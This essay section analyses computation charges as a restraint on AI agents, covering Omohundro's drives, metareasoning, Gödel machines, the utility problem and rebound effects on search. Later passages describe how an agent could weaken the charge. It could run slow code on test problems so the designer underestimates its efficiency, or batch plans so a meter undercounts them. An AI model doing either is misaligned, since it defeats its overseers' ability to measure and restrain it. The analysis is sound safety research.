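Even without a charge, thinking has an opportunity cost for any agent with limited time or hardware, which is the value of the best other use of the same computation. A chess program that spends half its clock on one move has less time for the others.

Adding the charge to the opportunity cost would count the same operation twice. Let v be the utility that the agent could get from one more operation on its other work, before any charge, and let p be the charge per operation. If v is greater than p, an agent that saves an operation on one task will use it on another. It pays p either way and gains v. If v is less than p, the agent leaves the processor idle and saves p. A saved operation is therefore worth

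max(v, p).

A charge below the opportunity cost adds nothing to the incentive to save computation. Once the charge is higher, it alone sets the value of saving.

In the running example from the break-even calculation, an agent with 1,000 tasks ahead can invest 1,000,000 operations and save a net 7,000,000. The table shows what this saving is worth to three agents. The first has no other use for the saved operations. The second could use 4,000,000 of them on other work worth 3 millionths of a unit of utility per operation, and the third could use all 7,000,000 that way. The calculation assumes the other work can wait until the saved operations become available.

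| Charge per operation (millionths of a unit) | No other use | Other use for 4,000,000 | Other use for all 7,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12 | 21 |
| 1 | 7 | 15 | 21 |
| 5 | 35 | 35 | 35 |

A charge matters most where computation would otherwise be abundant. An agent on a large server might have an hour to answer a question and need only a minute. If no other work is waiting and nobody benefits from an earlier answer, Omohundro's argument gives it no reason to cut the time to half a minute, so the charge creates the whole incentive. A charge of 1 millionth makes no difference to the busiest agent, because it would use the saved operations for other work and incur the same total charge.

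If the agent pays for computation in money, Omohundro's argument applies unchanged, because money is another limited resource. If the charge is instead a term in the agent's utility function, the agent has a reason to save computation even when nothing is scarce.

Bostrom describes an agent that has to make exactly 32 paperclips and faces no relevant penalty for doing extra work. Like the maximizer filling the cauldron, it can always make success slightly more certain, here by testing its paperclips again and acquiring resources for more tests. A charge for computation would eventually stop the testing, but it would also give the agent a reason, which it may not have had before, to look for a way of testing that uses less computation.

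### Saving computation at the expense of something else

Omohundro's efficiency drive covers all resources, while a computation charge covers only one. The resource balance principle implies that a charged agent should shift its work from computation to whatever can replace it. Omohundro expected efficiency to push systems to replace physical things with virtual ones, but a steep computation charge could do the opposite. For example, an agent that designs bridges might build and break ten physical models instead of running a simulation if it pays for computation but not for materials. A designer who added the charge to restrain the agent would then have caused it to take more physical action.

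What counts as efficient also depends on what the agent is charged for. Erasing a bit of information generates a certain minimum amount of heat, but a computation that can run backwards has no such minimum in principle. The Stanford talk describes a machine that runs a computation forwards, copies out the answer, and then runs everything backwards, so that only the copying has to generate heat. An agent charged for energy might rebuild itself to work this way, but one charged for operations would avoid it, because running a computation in both directions takes about twice as many operations.

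### Where the argument fails

An agent that has finished its work and expects no more needs no further resources, so Omohundro's argument gives it no reason to become more efficient. A charge gives it a reason only if it must keep computing anyway. The argument also assumes that resources are scarce, which is false of computation if it is practically unlimited. In that case, a charge does make up for the missing scarcity.

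A one-time improvement also leaves less for the next one to save. After a rewrite has reduced a task from 10,000 operations to 2,000, no later improvement can save more than 2,000 operations per task. A second rewrite that used 1,000,000 operations would need at least 500 tasks to save that many, compared with 125 for the first. For any fixed workload, the incentive to improve therefore runs out eventually, whatever the charge.

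In Omohundro's own account of agents with limited computation, the ability to improve oneself appears only near the end of a sequence of designs. He imagines a perfectly rational designer who builds the best agent possible within a given limit. If computation is severely restricted or very costly, the best agent always takes the same action. In a world with a reward at the far left and a punishment at the far right, for example, it always moves left. With slightly more computation, the best agent looks up a response to whatever it senses. The next designs can learn simple facts, such as which of two levers pays better, and later ones build models of the world and reason about them. With still more computation and a long enough lifetime, metareasoning, or reasoning about which computations to perform, becomes worthwhile. An agent that can redesign every part of itself comes later still. The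 same reasoning explains why insects persist alongside mammals, because in a simple enough environment a small brain is a better use of resources than a large one.

This suggests that a very high charge would favour fixed responses over self-improvement. But the designer in Omohundro's account doesn't pay for its own thinking, while a charged agent must pay to work out its new design. If the charge is high enough, the agent can't afford to find out which fixed response is best. At a somewhat lower charge, it might think hard once and then turn itself into something close to a lookup table, much as the sea squirt gives up part of its brain. Its later thinking would cost almost nothing, but it would have trouble reconsidering if its situation changed.

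Some agents might want only to save resources. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, as a rare case in which the usual drives may not appear, and argues that such a goal would limit its growth and power. Whether it would depends on whose resources the goal covers. If the goal covers only the AI's own computation, the obvious plan is to switch itself off. It would have no use for more efficient algorithms, which are worth investing in only for an agent that has both work to do and a reason to save resources while doing it. But if the goal is for the whole world to use few resources, the AI has reason to use some now to stop other people from using more later, and more efficient algorithms would help it do that.

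How long an agent runs matters only because it affects how many tasks the agent handles. An agent that runs for a minute and handles 1,000 tasks has more to gain from cheaper thinking than one that runs for a year and handles ten. An operator might also create an agent for a single request and then delete it, which would leave it too little work to recover most investments.

Short-lived agents can also benefit from one another's improvements. Suppose an operator starts 1,000 copies of an agent in turn, gives each of them one task, and lets them share a library of programs. If the first copy uses 1,000,000 operations to write a better program, it saves only 8,000 on its own task, a net increase of 992,000, but the group saves a net 7,000,000. The first copy will write the program if its utility function counts the computation of all the copies, but not if it counts only its own. A designer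 who wants to keep short-lived agents from working to reduce their computation would therefore do better to charge each one for its own computation alone. Even then, a copy that cared about the others' tasks could have Omohundro's original reason to write the program, if the others were short of time or hardware.

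## Deciding whether to invest when deciding also costs computation

The break-even calculation assumed that the agent already knew about an improvement, what it would cost, and how much it would save. A real agent has to find these things out, and it might pay for a million operations of searching without finding a faster algorithm. It therefore needs a way to judge whether to search, and that judgment also takes computation.

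### The value of a computation

An agent that makes such judgments is engaged in metareasoning. In 1991, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave metareasoning a formal basis by treating a computation as an action whose only benefit is that the agent may choose better afterwards. They defined the value of a computation as

VOC = expected improvement in the decision − cost of the computation.

The agent should keep computing while some available computation is expected to be worth more than it costs, and then act. A computation that can't change what the agent does is never worth its cost. Kinniment's stopping rule is a special case, in which the computation is one more draw.

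Her agent could safely consider one draw at a time, but an agent that does this can choose badly in other cases. Suppose an agent has a plan that is certainly worth 0.8. A rival plan has two unknown parts, each equally likely to contribute 0.5 or nothing, and checking a part costs 0.01. If the first check goes well, the rival's expected value rises only to 0.75, so no single check can change the agent's choice, and one check by itself is worth −0.01. But there is a 25% chance that both parts are good and the rival is worth 1, an improvement of 0.2. Checking the first part, and the second only if the first is good, gains 0.05 on average for an average cost of 0.015, so the agent should make the first check.

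An agent can't examine every possible sequence of computations in this way, because optimal metareasoning is itself computationally intractable, as Lieder, Callaway and colleagues (2017) point out in *Learning to select computations*. Their learning algorithm uses two quantities that are easier to calculate than a computation's true value and that lie on either side of it. The lower is the computation's value if the agent acts straight afterwards, and the upper is the value of knowing everything relevant. In the example, these are −0.01 and 0.05, and the true value is 0.035. The agent has to learn from experience where the true value lies between them. That learning uses computation before it helps with any decision, so getting better at metareasoning is an efficiency investment too.

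### Preparing for problems that haven't arrived

A faster algorithm may do nothing for the decision the agent faces now. Its benefit is spread over later decisions, so its value is the sum of the expected gains on all of them, minus the cost today. Horvitz (2001), in *Principles and applications of continual computation*, analysed a similar case. Computers often sit idle between bursts of work, and he asked how they should use that time to prepare for problems that might come next. He defined the expected value of precomputation as

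EVP = Σ p(Iᵢ) · EVC(Iᵢ, tᵢ),

where p(Iᵢ) is the probability that problem Iᵢ comes next and tᵢ is the idle time used on it. EVC, the expected value of computation, is his name for the expected gain from that work, net of its cost.

Suppose the aim is to answer the next problem as soon as possible. Each idle second used on an unsolved problem shortens the expected wait by a fraction of a second equal to the probability that the problem arrives. The best policy is therefore to work on the most likely problem until it is solved, then on the next most likely, regardless of how long each one takes. For example, suppose problem A has a 50% chance of arriving and takes 100 seconds, while B and C have chances of 30% and 20% and take 10 seconds each. With no preparation, the expected wait is 55 seconds. If the computer has 60 idle seconds and uses them all on A, the expected wait falls to 25 seconds.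 If it solves B and C first and uses the remaining 40 seconds on A, the expected wait is 30 seconds.

Delay can also do more harm for some problems than for others, as in emergency medicine. If the harm grows steadily, the computer should rank problems by their probability multiplied by the harm from each second's delay. A problem with a 10% chance of arriving then ranks above one with a 50% chance if a second's delay does more than five times as much harm.

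These policies take very little computation to follow. The computer has to rank the problems, but it doesn't need exact probabilities or to know how long it will be idle. Horvitz found a similarly simple rule for problems with diminishing returns, which is to always work on the one that currently offers the highest return per second. In general, though, allocating idle time is intractable. If returns increase as the work goes on, the best choice can depend on how much time is left. Rewriting one's own code often has increasing returns, since a half-finished rewrite usually saves nothing.

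In the simplest of these models, idle time is free. A computation charge that covers idle time changes the result. Let a be the charge for a second of computation and d the cost of making someone wait a second. Preparing for a problem that has probability p costs a now, and with probability p it saves both a and d later. It is worthwhile only if

p · (a + d) > a, or p > a/(a + d).

If d is three times a, the threshold is 25%, so the agent should prepare for A and B but not C. If nobody minds waiting, the threshold is 100%, and the agent should never prepare an answer before it is sure the answer will be needed. It can compute and store the answer on the first request, which uses no more computation and sometimes less. A charge on operations therefore encourages caching but discourages preparing answers in advance.

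An agent with no idle time can still prepare for later problems by taking time from its current one. *Models of Continual Computation* (Horvitz, 1997) extends the analysis to this case. The agent should stop refining its current answer once another second spent preparing would bring a larger expected gain, so it may accept a rougher answer than it would if it had no future work.

### Deciding how long to decide

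In the running example, an agent with 1,000 tasks ahead could use 1,000,000 operations on a rewrite and save a net 7,000,000. Suppose it isn't sure that a suitable algorithm exists. It thinks there is a 10% chance, and a thorough search, which would certainly find the algorithm if there is one, takes 900,000 operations. The search then has an expected gain of 700,000 and costs more than that, so the agent shouldn't begin it. But suppose a quick test taking 20,000 operations would show whether the algorithm exists. If the agent runs the test first and searches only if the result is positive, its expected net saving is

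0.1 · (7,000,000 − 900,000) − 20,000 = 590,000 operations.

The agent should run the test. But it seems the agent should first decide whether the test is worth running, and before that, whether that question is worth considering. If every decision about how much to think requires an earlier one, and each takes computation, the agent never gets started.

Omohundro replied to this regress in his Stanford talk by arguing that, at some point, acting has higher expected utility than thinking further about the action, so the sequence ends. The example shows why this is plausible. An agent that runs the test saves 590,000 operations on average, while one that knew the result in advance would save 610,000. Further thought about whether to run the test can therefore save at most 20,000 operations. The amount at stake has fallen from millions of operations to thousands in two steps, so the agent has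 little reason to think about the question for long.

Omohundro's reply assumes that thinking has a cost, which a computation charge ensures even for an agent with plenty of spare hardware. It also assumes that the expected benefit of more thinking eventually falls below that cost. A more demanding assumption is that the agent can tell when this has happened. The calculation above used a 10% chance, a 20,000-operation test and a saving of 7,000,000, and an agent needs some way to obtain such estimates. Even if there is a best point to stop, finding it may take more computation than stopping there saves.

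Omohundro suggested that a system could learn many of the estimates from experience, such as which inputs it tends to receive and how fast its algorithms run on them. A designer can also end the regress with a fixed rule. If deliberation at each level may use at most a tenth of the computation used at the level below, then all the levels together add at most

0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001 + … = 1/9,

or about 11%. This limits the waste but doesn't guarantee good decisions. Sometimes a rough upper bound is enough. An agent with 50 tasks ahead, at 10,000 operations each, can't save more than 500,000 operations by any method, so it can reject a rewrite costing 1,000,000 after a single multiplication.

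### Rewriting only after a proof

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine uses proofs to decide whether to rewrite itself. The machine starts with one program that does its ordinary work and another that searches for proofs (Schmidhuber, 2009, *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel*). The designer supplies axioms describing the hardware, the starting software, the environment and the utility function, typically the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life. The axioms also specify the cost of each hardware instruction, so a designer could include a charge for computation. With such axioms, the utility automatically includes the cost of searching for proofs, as Schmidhuber explains in *Completely Self-referential Optimal Reinforcement Learners*.

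The proof searcher looks for a piece of new code together with a proof that

u(switch to the new code now) > u(keep running the old code).

Once the machine finds both, it runs the new code if there is still time to switch. The new code may replace any of the machine's software, including the proof searcher. The right-hand side covers everything the old code would go on to do, including finding a better rewrite later, so the proof shows that switching now is better than waiting for an alternative. Schmidhuber calls this the global optimality theorem, and it holds if the axioms are consistent. Because the utility of switching includes the effects on all later rewrites, the machine doesn't need a separate proof at each level of reasoning about itself.

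The machine only has to prove which side is larger, not calculate either exactly. Schmidhuber's example is a change that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher. If installing it takes a negligible part of the machine's lifetime, a proof that the change is worthwhile may be easy to find. A machine with a 100-year lifetime might also prove that it should use 10 of those years to build faster hardware.

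The same method can lead the machine to abandon an investment. Schmidhuber imagines one that starts with AIXI(t,l), a general-purpose design by Marcus Hutter that examines every proof up to a length L before it does anything else. The time this takes grows as L · 2^L, which for L = 100 is about 10³². If the machine could earn the maximum reward by pressing a lever repeatedly, a short proof might show that it should interrupt the preparation and start pressing. It might then even delete its proof searcher, since it would gain nothing from more thinking.

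The theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever improve itself. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and the claim that a rewrite is useful may be one of them. More often, perhaps, a proof exists but the machine can't find it in time. Schmidhuber's initial searcher divides its time among proof-generating programs, giving longer ones a smaller share. The search finds a program's proof within a constant multiple of the time the program needs to produce it, but the constant can be enormous. If the programs are built from 64 possible instructions, one that is 10 instructions long might get about 1/10¹⁸ of the search time. If that program needed 1,000 steps to produce its proof, the machine would reach the proof after roughly 10²¹ steps, or more than 30,000 years at a billion steps a second.

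The machine also starts searching without a proof that the search is worthwhile. The designer decides how it initially divides its time between ordinary work and looking for proofs, and it keeps to that division until it proves that another would be better. If it were charged for every instruction, it could keep incurring charges for an unsuccessful search for as long as it ran. The designer's choice therefore ends the regress, much as the 10% rule did. A Gödel machine also needs stricter evidence than engineers normally require. A programmer might adopt a faster routine after testing it on a thousand cases, but a Gödel machine could do so only if it could prove from its axioms that the expected benefit was positive.

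### Searching and working at the same time

Hutter's 2002 "fastest algorithm for all well-defined problems" alternates between running the best program found so far and looking for a proof that another program is faster, without deciding whether to search. Omohundro says it spends almost all of its time on the best program. According to Schmidhuber, the search goes through proofs in order of length, looking for programs that provably give the right answer for every possible input within a stated time.

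If t(x) is the time that the fastest such program needs for input x, Hutter's algorithm takes at most about

(1 + ε) · t(x) + C.

The designer can make ε as small as desired, and C depends on the type of problem but not on the input. (Omohundro quotes a factor of five instead of 1 + ε.) For large enough inputs, C becomes negligible compared with t(x), so the algorithm runs nearly as fast as the best program without being given that program in advance.

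"Large enough" may be far larger than anything an agent will encounter. Schmidhuber says that the constants in such constructions are typically greater than 10¹⁰⁰⁰. An agent that invested 10¹⁰⁰⁰ operations once and then saved 8,000 on each task would need about 10⁹⁹⁶ tasks to break even. Hutter's algorithm uses a fixed search procedure, so it can't reduce these constants by learning to search better. A Gödel machine could in principle, but only after its initial searcher had found the necessary proof. The guarantee also compares Hutter's algorithm only with programs whose correctness and speed can be proved.

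Schmidhuber objects that the algorithm wastes time proving that a program works for every input, even if the user cares about only one. This matters less for an efficiency investment, because an agent with many tasks ahead wants a program that will work on inputs it hasn't seen yet. For an agent charged for computation, a more serious problem is that the algorithm ignores the computation used by the search. It would look for a faster way to do a task even if the agent was about to do that task for the last time. An agent using the VOC rule would skip that search, because even a successful one would finish too late to save anything.

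### When stored rules slowed programs down

Both designs adopt a change only if they can prove something about its speed or its utility. In the 1980s, researchers built programs that adopted changes much more freely, and some became slower as they learned. These programs used explanation-based learning, in which a program solves a problem, works out why a choice succeeded or failed, and stores the explanation as a general rule. One of the best known was PRODIGY, a planning system whose learning component was developed by Steven Minton. The planner uses its learned rules to select, reject or prefer options, to avoid exploring dead ends.

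The difficulty is that the planner has to test its rules at every step to see which of them apply. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring effective search control rules*, stated the condition for useful rules: the total benefit of applying them has to exceed the total cost of testing them. For a single rule, the average gain per step is

(saving when the rule applies) × (how often it applies) − (cost of testing it).

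Suppose a rule saves 5,000 operations whenever it applies, and testing whether it applies takes 50 operations at every step. If it applies once in 50 steps, it saves a net 50 operations per step. If it applies only once in 200 steps, it adds a net 25 per step. As the library of rules grows, testing them can take more operations than they save, which researchers called the utility problem.

An agent spends computation testing a bad rule at every step, not just once, so the loss grows with the amount of work. The rule that adds 25 operations per step wastes 25,000 operations over 1,000 steps and 250,000 over 10,000.

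The same problem appeared in Soar, a general problem-solving system that stores the result of each solved subproblem as a rule called a chunk. Milind Tambe, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom found that some chunks took more computation to match than they saved, and called them expensive chunks. Matching can be slow when each of a rule's conditions matches several facts, because the program may have to try many combinations. Ten conditions that each match three facts could produce as many as 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. Tambe and his colleagues proposed restricting how the system represented facts so that the combinations couldn't multiply in this way.

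Kim and Rosenbloom, in *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules*, later called a rule expensive if using it takes more computation than the original problem solving from which the system learned it. They regarded this as an avoidable defect in the learning procedure. The original problem solving has a structure that limits what the program tries, and a rule that loses this structure can make the program consider far more combinations than it did the first time. They proposed preserving the structure in the rule. This removes one source of the utility problem, but a rule that takes little computation to test can still use more than it saves if the program tests it constantly and hardly ever applies it.

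PRODIGY dealt with the wider problem by trying to learn only rules likely to be useful. It then estimated from training problems how much computation each one used, how often it applied and how much computation it saved. Zito-Wolf (1991), reviewing Minton's 1988 book on the system in *Book Review*, describes a utility monitor that filtered out rules not worth keeping. Minton tested the system in three domains.

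Oren Etzioni, one of Minton's collaborators, noted in *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works* that explanation-based learning fails to speed up problem solving in some domains. He attributed PRODIGY's success to nonrecursive explanations, which don't repeat the same reasoning an indefinite number of times. A recursive explanation about a stack of blocks, for example, might repeat a step for every block, so the program stores a separate rule for each height of stack. Etzioni also predicted from his theory that a program called STATIC, which transforms the description of a domain in advance, could match PRODIGY's learning in some cases.

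Judging rules separately can also mislead, because two rules may save the same work. If each would steer the planner away from the same dead end, the second saves nothing once the first is in place, but the planner still has to test it. *COMPOSER*, another learning system built on PRODIGY's planner, accounts for this. It solves training problems with the rules it has already adopted, gathers statistics on new candidates, and improves its set of rules step by step. Its training problems must be sampled randomly from a fixed distribution, so the statistics may not hold if the agent's work changes.

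Selective retention also takes computation. An agent can solve extra problems just to evaluate its rules, or it can gather statistics during its ordinary work and keep bad rules until it has enough evidence to delete them. In 1,000 steps, the bad rule described above would waste 25,000 operations but apply only about five times, which is little evidence for estimating how often it will apply in future.

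## Why cheaper thinking can mean more optimization

Suppose an agent installs an improvement that saves computation. Its utility function still includes the same charge per operation, and the agent hasn't interfered with the meter. It may still optimize harder than before, because its designer set the charge for an agent that thought less efficiently. When each unit of search takes fewer operations, the agent is charged less for it and has reason to search more, an effect known as rebound.

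### A longer search for a smaller charge

The agent in *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* examines plans worth between 0 and 1 and stops once it finds one worth more than 1 − √(2c), where c is the charge per plan. In the post, Kinniment doesn't examine how the agent's behaviour changes when c falls, so the worked cases below are new calculations using her model.

A plan exceeds the threshold with probability √(2c). An agent with a worthless default therefore examines 1/√(2c) plans on average, and its total charge averages

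c · 1/√(2c) = √(c/2).

If a unit of computation is charged at 0.01 and each plan takes eight units, c is 0.08. Suppose one rewrite reduces the computation per plan to two units and another to half a unit.

| Units per plan | Charge per plan (c) | Stopping threshold | Average plans examined | Average units used | Average total charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 20 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.8 | 5 | 10 | 0.1 |
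| 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.9 | 10 | 5 | 0.05 |

After both rewrites, the meter shows a quarter of the original computation, but the agent examines four times as many plans and accepts only one in ten. If plans worth more than 0.999 are the dangerous ones, the share of searches that end with a dangerous plan rises from 1 in 400 to 1 in 100, even though a designer who watched only the meter would think the agent had become more restrained.

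Rebound also makes the rewrite more attractive. If the agent kept its old threshold of 0.6, the first rewrite would save it 0.15 per search. Raising the threshold to 0.8 increases the gain to 0.2 per search, because the better plans are worth more than the extra searching. With a one-time charge of 1.5, the rewrite would break even after 8 searches rather than 10.

The same thing can happen with the cauldron, where the extra precautions are worth 0.0009 units of utility. If the agent is charged 0.002 units for the computation needed to find them, it doesn't look. Once it can do the same thinking with a quarter of the computation, the charge falls to 0.0005 units, and it looks for them.

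If the charge also covers carrying out plans, better algorithms can change which plans the agent prefers as well as how long it searches. Suppose a simple plan is worth 0.7 and takes 10 units of computation to carry out, and an elaborate one is worth 0.9 and takes 50. At 0.01 per unit, the agent prefers the simple plan, which is worth 0.6 after the charge, compared with 0.4 for the elaborate one. If the agent learns to carry out any plan with a quarter of the computation, it prefers the elaborate plan, which is then worth 0.775 after the charge, compared with 0.675 for the simple one.

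### When the total charge rises as well

Kinniment uses a uniform distribution of plan values as an example, but her model allows any distribution. Most plans might instead be ordinary and a few extremely valuable, as in a Pareto distribution with minimum 1 and exponent 2. The chance that a plan is worth more than x is then 1/x² for any x of at least 1, so one plan in 100 is worth more than 10, and one in 10,000 is worth more than 100.

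If the agent's best plan so far is worth v, a new one beats it with probability 1/v². The plans that beat it are worth 2v on average, which is an improvement of v. The expected gain from examining one more plan is therefore

(1/v²) · v = 1/v,

and the agent stops once v is above 1/c. A plan exceeds that threshold with probability c², so the agent examines 1/c² plans on average, for an average total charge of

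c · 1/c² = 1/c.

At a charge of 0.1 per plan, the agent accepts the first plan worth at least 10, after examining 100 plans on average, for a total charge of 10. If better code halves the charge per plan to 0.05, the agent waits for a plan worth at least 20 and examines 400 plans on average, for a total charge of 20. Each plan takes half as much computation, but the agent uses twice as much altogether. If the dangerous plans are those worth more than 100, the share of searches that end with one rises from 1% to 4%. In this case, the designer could spot the problem from the increase in metered computation.

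### What decides between the two cases

In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's total use of coal, because they made steam power cheaper and industry used much more of it. Economists now call this the Jevons paradox, or backfire. *The Rebound Effect* (Dimitropoulos and Sorrell, 2006) defines when it happens using an elasticity, which is the percentage by which people use more of a service, such as driving or heating, when the equipment that provides it becomes 1% more efficient. Total energy use falls if the elasticity is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. With an elasticity of 0.1, for example, drivers whose cars become 10% more efficient use about 9% less fuel.

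For a searching agent, the service is the examination of plans. Its elasticity is 0.5 in the uniform case and 2 in the Pareto case, so as thinking gets cheaper, total computation falls in the first and rises in the second. The difference comes from the likely size of the next improvement. With uniform values, the average improvement shrinks from 0.2 to 0.1 as the value of the agent's best plan rises from 0.6 to 0.8. With Pareto values, it grows from 10 to 20 as the best plan's value rises from 10 to 20. Backfire occurs when improvements get larger as the best plan gets better. The exponential distribution lies between these cases because its average improvement stays the same. If that average is 1 and the charge per plan is c, the agent examines 1/c plans on average, so its total charge averages 1 however small c becomes.

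A bounded utility function eventually stops backfire. Suppose the designer of the Pareto agent caps the value of every plan at 50. As c falls from 0.1 to 0.0025, the average total charge rises from 6.9 to a peak of 12.5 at c = 0.02, then falls to 4.9. The agent searches harder throughout, and the average number of plans it examines rises from 69 to 1,975, though that average can never exceed 2,500.

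Both kinds of case exist outside AI. A summary of research on household energy from CCCEP (2015), a British centre for climate economics, measures rebound as the share of the expected saving that extra use cancels. The estimates range from 3% to 87% for car travel and from 1% to 60% for heating, with a best guess of 10% to 30% for both. All are below 100%, so total energy use still falls. In the uniform example, rebound cancels a third of the saving from the first rewrite. People tend to run out of uses for more heating. Dimitropoulos and Sorrell expect rebound in heating to shrink quickly once rooms are warmer than 22°C, and they note that it is often larger in poorer households, which are further from having enough heat to begin with.

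Human brains may have grown because their algorithms improved. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, imagines a mutation that lets a human brain do the same work with 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If more thinking brought little extra benefit, the brain should then evolve to be smaller. But as our ancestors' brains improved, they also grew, to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky concludes that better algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more worthwhile, which he describes as a case of the Jevons paradox. He admits that this gives almost no idea of how large the returns were, and that they may have levelled off since.

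Neither example shows how the values of plans are distributed for an AI system. The designer can partly control this distribution by choosing the goal. If utility rises with every bucket of water, a few extreme plans can score a thousand times higher than the intended one, as in the Pareto case. If utility is 1 for a full cauldron and 0 otherwise, all the good plans score close to 1, and a better algorithm is more likely to reduce the total charge, though the agent would still examine more plans.

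The rebound is smaller when computation is only part of the cost of thinking. Dimitropoulos and Sorrell point out that driving also takes time, which a more efficient engine doesn't save. Suppose half of the 0.08 per plan is a charge for computation and half is the cost of delay, and a rewrite cuts the computation charge to a quarter but leaves the delay cost unchanged. Then c falls to 0.05 rather than 0.02, the threshold rises to 0.68 rather than 0.8, and the agent examines 3.2 plans on average instead of 5. Charging for time as well as operations therefore preserves more of the agent's mildness when its code improves, unless the new code also saves time.

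It also matters whether the agent can use what it saves. In Kinniment's model, a lower charge leaves the agent with more utility, which it can't use for anything else. But an agent that pays an operator's bill from a fixed budget can spend the savings on other tasks, so it may search harder on those even if it already searches as long as it wants on the original task.

### Repeated self-improvement

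An agent that has improved itself once may find the next improvement with less computation, since it can use its better algorithms to look for it. But it also has less computation left to save.

In the running example, the first rewrite takes 1,000,000 operations and reduces each task from 10,000 operations to 2,000, so it breaks even after 125 tasks. Suppose a second rewrite would reduce each task by the same factor, to 400 operations. If the first rewrite also made the agent five times faster at finding rewrites, the second would take 200,000 operations and save 1,600 per task, so it would also break even after 125 tasks. A third would take 40,000 operations, save 320 per task and break even at the same point. An agent with 1,000 tasks ahead would continue, although all its rewrites together could never take more than 1,250,000 operations or save more than 10,000 per task.

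If the first rewrite didn't speed up the search for improvements, the second would still take 1,000,000 operations to find, and it would break even at 625 tasks. The third would break even at 3,125, so the agent with 1,000 tasks would stop after two. It would also stop after two if it became five times faster at finding rewrites but each one was five times harder to find than the last.

Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, expects ordinary self-improvement to reach diminishing returns quickly, because a system finds the easy improvements first. In his hypothetical example, a program that speeds up other programs might gain 20% the first time it runs on its own code, 3% the second time, and nothing after a few more rounds. If an agent saved computation at the same rates, two rounds would cut its charge per plan in the uniform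 case from 0.08 to 0.062 and raise its threshold only from 0.6 to 0.65. With Pareto values and a starting charge of 0.1, however, the same savings would raise the average number of plans from 100 to 166.

Yampolskiy makes an exception for recursive self-improvement, in which a system gets better at improving itself. Theorists have supposed that such a system could avoid diminishing returns, but in 2015 he knew of no working example. A working system would still face limits from physics and from the problems themselves. Once a program plays checkers perfectly, for instance, no improvement can make it play better.

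Yudkowsky asks how much further improvement a system gets when it uses the results of one improvement to find the next. He compares this to a nuclear pile, where each neutron leads on average to k new ones, and the reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. An AI might likewise run out of improvements, or each one might lead to a larger one. The case for running out is that many problems need exponentially more computation for each equal step in performance. If 1,000 units of work produce an improvement equal to their natural logarithm, the gain is 6.908 units, and adding those to the original 1,000 raises the improvement only to 6.915. Yudkowsky thinks the returns are probably large, partly because human intelligence evolved without an exponential increase in brain size, which is indirect evidence about software.

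The two arguments are partly about different systems. Yampolskiy's compiler has a fixed job, so no improvement can save more than all the computation that job takes, while Yudkowsky has in mind a system that goes on to do more and harder work. In the search model, the amount of work isn't fixed, and the distribution of the plans' values determines whether the next improvement is worth more or less than the last. With uniform values, repeatedly cutting the computation per plan to a quarter raises the agent's net utility per search by 0.2, then 0.1, then 0.05, and all further improvements together can't add more than another 0.05. With Pareto values, successive halvings of that computation add 10, then 20, then 40.

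Yudkowsky gives a business example of the same pattern. Paying $1 million to make every process 1% better is a terrible investment for a company worth $10 million and a great one for a company worth $1 billion. The Pareto agent becomes more like the larger company with each improvement, because it then uses more computation and so has more to gain from the next one.

Diminishing returns therefore keep the agent mild only if they set in early. In the uniform case, an agent that stopped after two rewrites because a third wasn't worth the computation would already have a threshold of 0.9.

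### Repairing the price

The simplest repair is to raise the price of computation as the agent becomes more efficient. When the agent cuts its use from eight units a plan to two, the designer raises the price from 0.01 to 0.04 a unit, so the charge per plan stays at 0.08 and the threshold at 0.6. If the agent knew the price would rise at once to match its efficiency, it would gain nothing from a rewrite, because its later charges would be the same as before. If the price rose only after a delay, the rewrite in the running example would be worthwhile only if the agent could do more than 125 tasks before the increase.

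But the designer has to find out how efficient the agent is, and the agent benefits if the estimate is too low. If the designer measures efficiency on test problems, the agent has a reason to use slow code on them. Mistakes matter most when rare plans are very valuable. A designer who mistook a fourfold improvement for a twofold one would set c at half the intended level, and the Pareto agent would examine four times as many plans as intended. Improvements can also be uneven. If a rewrite makes an agent four times as efficient at planning journeys but no better at translating, the new price raises the charge for each candidate translation from 0.08 to 0.32, and the agent accepts any translation worth more than 0.2.

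A flat charge for each plan the agent considers, regardless of the computation involved, avoids these problems. Kinniment's model already has such a charge, because she assumes a perfect measure of thinking. Faster code would leave c at 0.08. But the designer needs a way to count plans, and a program can evaluate a whole family of plans at once, or rule most of them out with a rough test that doesn't look like considering them. Suppose the agent learns to examine plans in batches of ten and the meter counts each batch as one plan. Its threshold rises from 0.6 to 0.84, and it examines about 12 plans on average for a total charge of about 0.1.

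Even an accurate count wouldn't measure improvements in the quality of the plans. If the agent learned to think only of plans worth between 0.5 and 1, its threshold at a charge of 0.08 would rise to 0.72. It would examine about 1.8 plans instead of 2.5 but choose higher-scoring ones.

A hard cap on operations keeps computation from rising, but it doesn't prevent rebound, because an agent that needs less computation per plan can examine more plans within the cap. This also gives the agent a reason to become more efficient. With a cap of 32 units and no charge, an agent that uses eight units per plan examines four plans, and the best is worth 0.8 on average. After the first rewrite it examines 16 plans, and the average best rises to 0.94. After the second it examines 64, and the average best rises to 0.98. With the charge instead of the cap, it would have examined only 5 plans after the first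 rewrite and 10 after the second. The cap limits the search more than the charge does in the Pareto case, where a few plans are very valuable. Halving the computation per plan doubles the number of plans under a cap, but in the Pareto case it can quadruple the number under the charge. With either distribution of plan values, the designer would have to lower the cap as the agent improved, which again means measuring its efficiency.

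A commenter on Kinniment's post proposed charging the agent for negentropy, a measure of how far a physical system is from complete disorder, as a more fundamental unit than computing time or energy. The commenter thought this would make the system "genuinely bounded" but didn't explain how. One advantage is that erasing information uses up negentropy on any machine, so the agent couldn't avoid the charge simply by moving its computation to another computer, provided the meter covered both. There is also a physical minimum to how much negentropy each erasure uses, which would limit how far the agent could reduce the charge for ordinary computation.

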